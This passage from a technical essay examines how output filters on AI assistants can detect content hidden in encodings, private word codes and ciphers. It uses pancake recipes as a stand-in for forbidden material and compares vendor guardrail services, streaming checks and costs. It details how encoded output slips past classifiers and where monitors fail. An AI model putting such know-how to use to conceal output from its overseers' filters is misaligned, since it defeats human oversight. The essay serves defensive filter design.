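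The test included no harmless text in the seven codes, so the probe may have learned to recognize the use of a code rather than the harmful content. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, and adding one family of codes to its training data improved it dramatically. This is some evidence that the probe was detecting codes, because plain-text training should have worked better if activations represented harmful content in the same way with and without a code.

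A fine-tuning provider might be satisfied with detecting the code, since few customers have a good reason to teach a model a secret code, but an output filter for a general assistant has to determine what the text means. The probe's success is also provisional because Youstra and colleagues didn't test it against people trying to evade it.

The provider may also be able to find the key in the training data, which it usually has. Examples that teach a model a code have to show in some way how the code corresponds to plain language. The provider could search for that correspondence before training and give it to the output filter.

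### When more context makes a classifier worse

Extra text can make a classifier less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that search a collection of documents before answering. Five classifiers judged about 54,000 answers to harmful requests. They judged each answer together with its request, once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added and once without.

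The passages changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average. The team checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. If that sample is typical, wrong verdicts rose by about 2.4 percentage points (8.4% × (64% − 36%)).

A single passage caused most of the effect, so shortening the context may not help much. For four of the five guards, passages related to the request changed more verdicts than random ones. Giving the guards more time to reason, or warning them about the extra text, helped only slightly.

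This is a problem for a filter that looks for keys in files and web pages, because most of them will contain no key. The operator could run one check on the request and answer and a second with the documents included, then block the answer if either check flags it. Like other added checks, the second check would add false alarms.

### Using the conversation to decode the answer

The conversation can reveal how to decode an output, but the classifier or another program still has to do the decoding. The small guard models that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked almost nothing written in Base64 and similar codes, even when the encoding was named.

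For a code made of ordinary words, a capable exchange classifier may be able to do this itself. A filter can also do it explicitly. Suppose the user writes, "Call pancakes umbrellas, batter rain and pans roofs." The assistant later answers, "Pour some rain onto the hot roof and turn the umbrella when bubbles appear." The filter would:

1. search the conversation for definitions and list the three pairs of words;
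2. replace the code words in a copy of the answer, which gives "Pour some batter onto the hot pan and turn the pancake when bubbles appear";
3. send the conversation, the original answer and the decoded copy to the classifier.

The first step is the hardest because, while a pattern search can find an explicit instruction such as "call X Y", finding a code that the user taught through examples or changed halfway through the conversation requires a language model. The word list may also be in Base64, so the filter should run its ordinary decoders on the conversation before searching it.

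Mistakes in the list should cause few false alarms, because a wrong substitution tends to produce nonsense. If a user mentions that their daughter calls pancakes umbrellas and then asks how to dry a real umbrella, the decoded copy would advise them to leave the pancake open in the hall. A classifier that detects recipes is unlikely to flag this advice.

The conversation can help even more with ciphers, because a program applies a key exactly. If the keyword of a Vigenère cipher is one of 2,000 different words in the conversation, a program can try them all almost instantly, and this works even on an answer too short for the usual attack. The key entropy is then only log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. By Shannon's formula, 11/3.2 ≈ 3.4 letters should be enough to identify the right word, though requiring about 15 would be safer.

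A decoder is more useful when it has the conversation, which may contain the key to a code, and its output gives the exchange classifier readable text. There seems to be no published test of a decoder that takes its key from the conversation. An operator could run one using pancake recipes written in a private code and a classifier meant to flag pancake recipes. The classifier would get the answer alone, then the answer with the conversation, then both with a decoded copy. Salad recipes in the same code would show whether the classifier was flagging pancakes or any use of the code.

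## What to do with output that cannot be read, and what screening costs

Sometimes a filter runs out of ways to read a string. The decoders find nothing, the cipher solver returns nonsense and the conversation contains no key, but the filter still has to deliver the answer or hold it back. Three answers with unreadable strings show what is at stake:

- A programming assistant writes a configuration file that contains an access token. The token is random, so it has no plain text.
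- A puzzle setter asks for a 20-letter quotation in a substitution cipher, which is too short for a solver to be reliable.
- A cooking assistant writes a pancake recipe in a cipher that the filter can't solve.

| Policy | Access token | Puzzle | Concealed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |
| Block | Lost | Lost | Stopped |
| Ask the model for the plain text | There is none | The filter can check the quotation | Depends on whether the model gives the true text |
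| Use a stronger classifier or a person | Still unreadable, but the context may explain it | Perhaps readable | Depends on the cipher |
| Allow encoded output only for approved users | Arrives with approval | Arrives with approval | Stopped unless the user has approval |

### Delivering or blocking

Suppose a share p of the flagged strings conceals forbidden content. If delivering such a string does harm h and blocking a harmless one costs b, blocking is the better policy when:

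h / b > (1 − p) / p

In the earlier example where 0.94% of flags were correct, the right-hand side is about 105. Blocking every flagged answer would then make sense only if one concealed recipe did more than 105 times as much damage as one wrongly blocked answer. That seems unlikely for pancake recipes, but a company worried about weapons could easily judge the damage to be that much greater.

The value of p also depends on the product, so blocking suits a cooking assistant better than a programming assistant, which prints many harmless hashes and tokens.

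The filter can handle some tokens without decoding them. If a token appears verbatim in a file the programmer pasted into the conversation, delivering it gives the programmer nothing new. If it came from somewhere else, it may be a leaked password, which the operator might want to block whether or not it hides a message. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends a filter for access keys written into generated code.

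Google's Gemini models have a related rule for languages. The reference pages for React Native Firebase, a library for building apps, list "unsupported language" among the reasons an answer can end. In the forum post *Unsupported language when certain names are present*, a developer who had sorted thousands of names of fungi and bacteria reports that certain Latin names made the call fail. This is one user's account, but such false alarms can be expected when a system rejects text for its form.

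### Asking the model for the plain text

The filter can prompt the model to restate the string in plain language. If the filter then delivers only the restatement, the classifier can read and block the concealed recipe, but the puzzle setter receives the puzzle already solved and the programmer doesn't receive the token.

Alternatively, the filter can classify the model's restatement and deliver the original. However, a user who got the model to conceal a harmful recipe may also have got it to restate the recipe as a harmless one. The filter should therefore also require the encoding method and key, and use a program to confirm that they turn the restatement into the original string.

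For a long substitution cipher, a text that passes this check is almost certainly the only sensible reading. The puzzle setter's 20 letters could have several, although the model would have to find a harmless one to mislead the filter. If the key is random and as long as the message, finding a harmless reading is easy. Every text of the right length has a key that fits, so a match is no evidence of what the user will read.

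### Stronger checks and approved users

OpenAI documents a version of the stronger check for GPT-5.6, though it covers cybersecurity and biology rather than encoded text. OpenAI pauses some answers while an additional automated check runs, then either resumes them or displays a notice that the content can't be shown. If an account makes many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the check on all its requests, including unrelated ones. The user can sometimes retry with a faster, less capable model that doesn't use the additional check.

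A filter could hold answers with unreadable strings in the same way. A stronger classifier may solve the puzzle, but no classifier or human reviewer can decode a random token. The conversation may still make the token's purpose obvious to a reviewer. Human review is too slow for a chat and requires someone to read a private conversation, so it makes more sense for repeated flags on one account than for single answers.

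OpenAI also runs a Trusted Access programme for security professionals and biology researchers. Approval isn't automatic, and other safeguards still apply to approved users. An operator could similarly turn encoded output off by default and make it available on request. This would suit the cooking assistant, where hardly anyone needs it. On a programming assistant, nearly everyone would qualify, so the restriction would achieve little. The puzzle setter probably wouldn't apply for permission just to make one puzzle. Approval also wouldn't prevent a user from receiving a concealed recipe.

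### What Amazon documents

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a filtering service from Amazon's cloud business. AWS describes three layers of protection against encoded text:

1. Encoded requests go through to the model, and the service checks the model's answer against the customer's policies.
2. A filter for prompt attacks blocks requests for encoded answers.
3. Customers with stricter needs can ban encoded content altogether, in requests and answers, by defining it as a "denied topic". AWS gives one example that covers encodings in general and one for Morse code only.

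AWS decided against decoding every variant of a request because people can nest encodings or mix encoded and plain text. Detecting and decoding them all in real time would take a lot of computation and cause false alarms. Checking the model's answer avoids this, since AWS expects the check to catch harmful content however the user encoded the request.

That works as long as the answer is in plain language. AWS acknowledges that a user might ask the model to encode its answer, which could make harmful content harder to detect, and offers the prompt attack filter as the remedy. But this filter checks the request, so it helps only when it identifies what the user is asking for. AWS's example request openly mentions harmful topics. It is unclear whether the filter would also block a programmer's request for a harmless greeting in Base64.

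A customer who bans encoded content blocks output for both the programmer and the puzzle setter, as the "block" row of the table shows. The ban's effectiveness also depends on how well the service recognizes encoded text from the customer's written definition. AWS's post gives no block rates or false alarm rates for any of the three layers.

The objections to decoding everything are much weaker when applied only to common encodings. Decoding Base64 takes almost no time, and mistaken decodings should cause few false alarms. An operator could run a short list of decoders before the output check and skip the rare variants.

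### What other providers document

Some services don't check answers unless the customer arranges it. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends "custom guardrails", which check only the request, before it reaches the model. To screen answers, a customer has to send them to Mistral's separate moderation service, which scores either a single text or a conversation. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which connects a company's traffic to Amazon's filters, also checks only input unless the customer changes the setting. By contrast, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the answer through its classifiers.

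If a system screens only inputs, an answer in Base64 gets through just as one in English does, because nothing checks the output. An operator should confirm that outputs are screened before working on decoders.

Providers also differ on what happens when a check can't run. Mistral lets customers choose whether to block a request if the moderation service fails. Google Cloud says its screening service, Model Armor, skips files larger than 4 MB. LiteLLM, gateway software that can send attachments to Model Armor, blocks these oversized files by default, along with Base64 attachments that fail to decode. Operators can choose to let both kinds through unscanned.

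These rules cover user input, but an output decoder has to make the same choice when a string is too large to decompress or has a damaged character in the middle. Blocking by default is easier to justify for attachments than for answers, because a file labeled as Base64 that doesn't decode is probably broken, while an unreadable string in an answer may be what the user asked for.

### Decoding while the answer streams

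AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks on streamed answers. If the model is writing a recipe in Base64, a 50-character piece may end in the middle of a four-character group.

If the recipe line about whisking flour, eggs and milk is encoded with its spaces and punctuation this time, the first 50 Base64 characters contain 12 complete groups of four, which decode to "Whisk the flour, eggs and milk into ". The decoder has to keep the two leftover characters and add them to the front of the next piece, or every later group will start in the wrong place.

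With that small correction, the decoder can turn streamed Base64 into plain text only a few characters behind the model. A solver for simple substitution ciphers needs at least 30 letters, and preferably 75 or more, so the filter has to hold back more text than with Base64 before it can judge any of it.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check streamed output on Bedrock. By default, the service holds each piece until the check finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately and blocks only the pieces that come after it finds forbidden content. Microsoft offers the same choice, according to its *Content streaming*, and guarantees that its asynchronous warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden content. In Base64, 1,000 characters encode 750 characters of plain English text, enough for a short recipe.

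Microsoft advises applications that use the asynchronous mode to remove text they have already displayed. By then, the user may have copied the text, or a program may have saved it. Even a filter that works during streaming can leave part of an answer behind. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response that still contains its opening words after a classifier has stopped it. The application then has to remove or rephrase the request that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation, because continuing leads to more refusals. A programmer whose harmless token triggered the classifier can therefore lose the context of a long session.

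A sensible compromise for an operator would be to stream ordinary prose normally and hold text back when a run of characters looks encoded. In `Tonight, make this dish: cGFuY2FrZXM=`, the operator would show the first four words immediately and hold back only the string. OpenAI also delays output selectively, but by user. If someone may be violating its policies, it can hold the whole answer until additional checks finish, and the user receives no text if the answer fails them.

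### What the checks cost

AWS bills by the "text unit", which is up to 1,000 characters checked by one safeguard, such as a content filter or a filter for personal information. A 600-character piece costs a full unit. The table applies these rules to a 5,000-character answer and three safeguards.

| Characters per check | Checks | Text units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the default) | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 15 |
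| 5,000 (the finished answer) | 1 | 15 |

Lengthening the pieces to 1,000 characters cuts the cost by a factor of 20. Going beyond that reduces the number of calls but not the number of text units. Fewer calls still help, because a service limits how many it accepts. AWS describes a scenario in which 15 developers using a coding assistant with the default interval exceed the limit within minutes, and their code stalls mid-stream.

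Screening decoded text as well as the original costs more. If the 5,000 characters are all Base64, they decode to 3,750 characters, which cost four more units per safeguard and raise the total from 15 units to 27. This extra charge applies only to answers in which a decoder found something. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says the company's moderation service is free, but that service missed everything in Youstra and colleagues' letter codes, so it needs a decoder in front of it.

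A blocked answer isn't free either. Microsoft charges for the prompt and for everything the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

For code, AWS suggests checking at a few points instead of continuously: when the user's request arrives, when the code is complete, and when the assistant saves it to a file. This suits a decoder because it has whole strings to decode. However, AWS's sample program cuts a file into pieces of 1,000 characters and checks each one separately, which could split an encoded string, so the operator should decode the file before cutting it.

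Another of AWS's suggestions for saving money conflicts with using an exchange classifier. AWS recommends checking only the user's newest message, perhaps 200 characters, because rechecking the system prompt and earlier conversation each time costs money. But the earlier conversation may contain the word list for a private code. Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated work while keeping the context.

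Translation and rewriting cost more because a model has to write new text, not just score existing text. If a rewriter is as large as the assistant, rewriting an answer costs about as much as writing it did. An operator can reduce the average by sending only suspicious answers to the rewriter. If the detector costs d per answer, passes on a share q and the rewriter costs r, then:

average added cost = d + q × r

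Suppose the detector uses 0.1% as much compute as writing the answer, and it passes 1% of answers to a rewriter that uses as much compute as writing the answer. Together they add an average of 1.1% to the compute for each answer. If a rewrite takes five seconds, the average added delay is 0.05 seconds, but one user in a hundred waits the full five seconds and the rest notice no delay.

This saving is smaller for translation, because every non-English answer has to be translated. If 40% of a product's answers aren't in English, q is at least 0.4. A small dedicated translation model lowers r, and earlier results from X-Guard suggest how that can affect accuracy.

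### Checks that ignore the content

Some checks don't involve reading the text, so they avoid the problem of unreadable output. Suppose the cooking company also runs an agent that orders groceries and can send data only to one supplier's address. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send customer details to another address, the system blocks the message whether the details are in English, Base64 or a cipher with a secret key. Rahman and Kim conclude that the dependable defences for agents either restrict destinations in this way or keep secret data away from any component that reads untrusted text.

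The check depends on the list of addresses. If the company changes supplier, the agent can't place an order until someone updates the list. An agent that has to write to arbitrary customers can't have a closed list at all. Data can still leak to an address on the list.

In a chat, every answer is meant for the user, so a check on where the output is going passes a waffle recipe, an access token and a pancake recipe written in cipher.

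Keeping the secret from the assistant works better in principle, since an assistant that can't produce a pancake recipe can't hide one in its output. The company can leave pancakes out of the recipe collection that its assistant searches. But any general language model was trained on thousands of pancake recipes, and the company can't easily remove what it learned from them.

Length limits also apply regardless of content. They reduce how much an answer can conceal, but a usable pancake recipe fits into 300 characters, and a cooking assistant limited to fewer could hardly explain how to make anything else.
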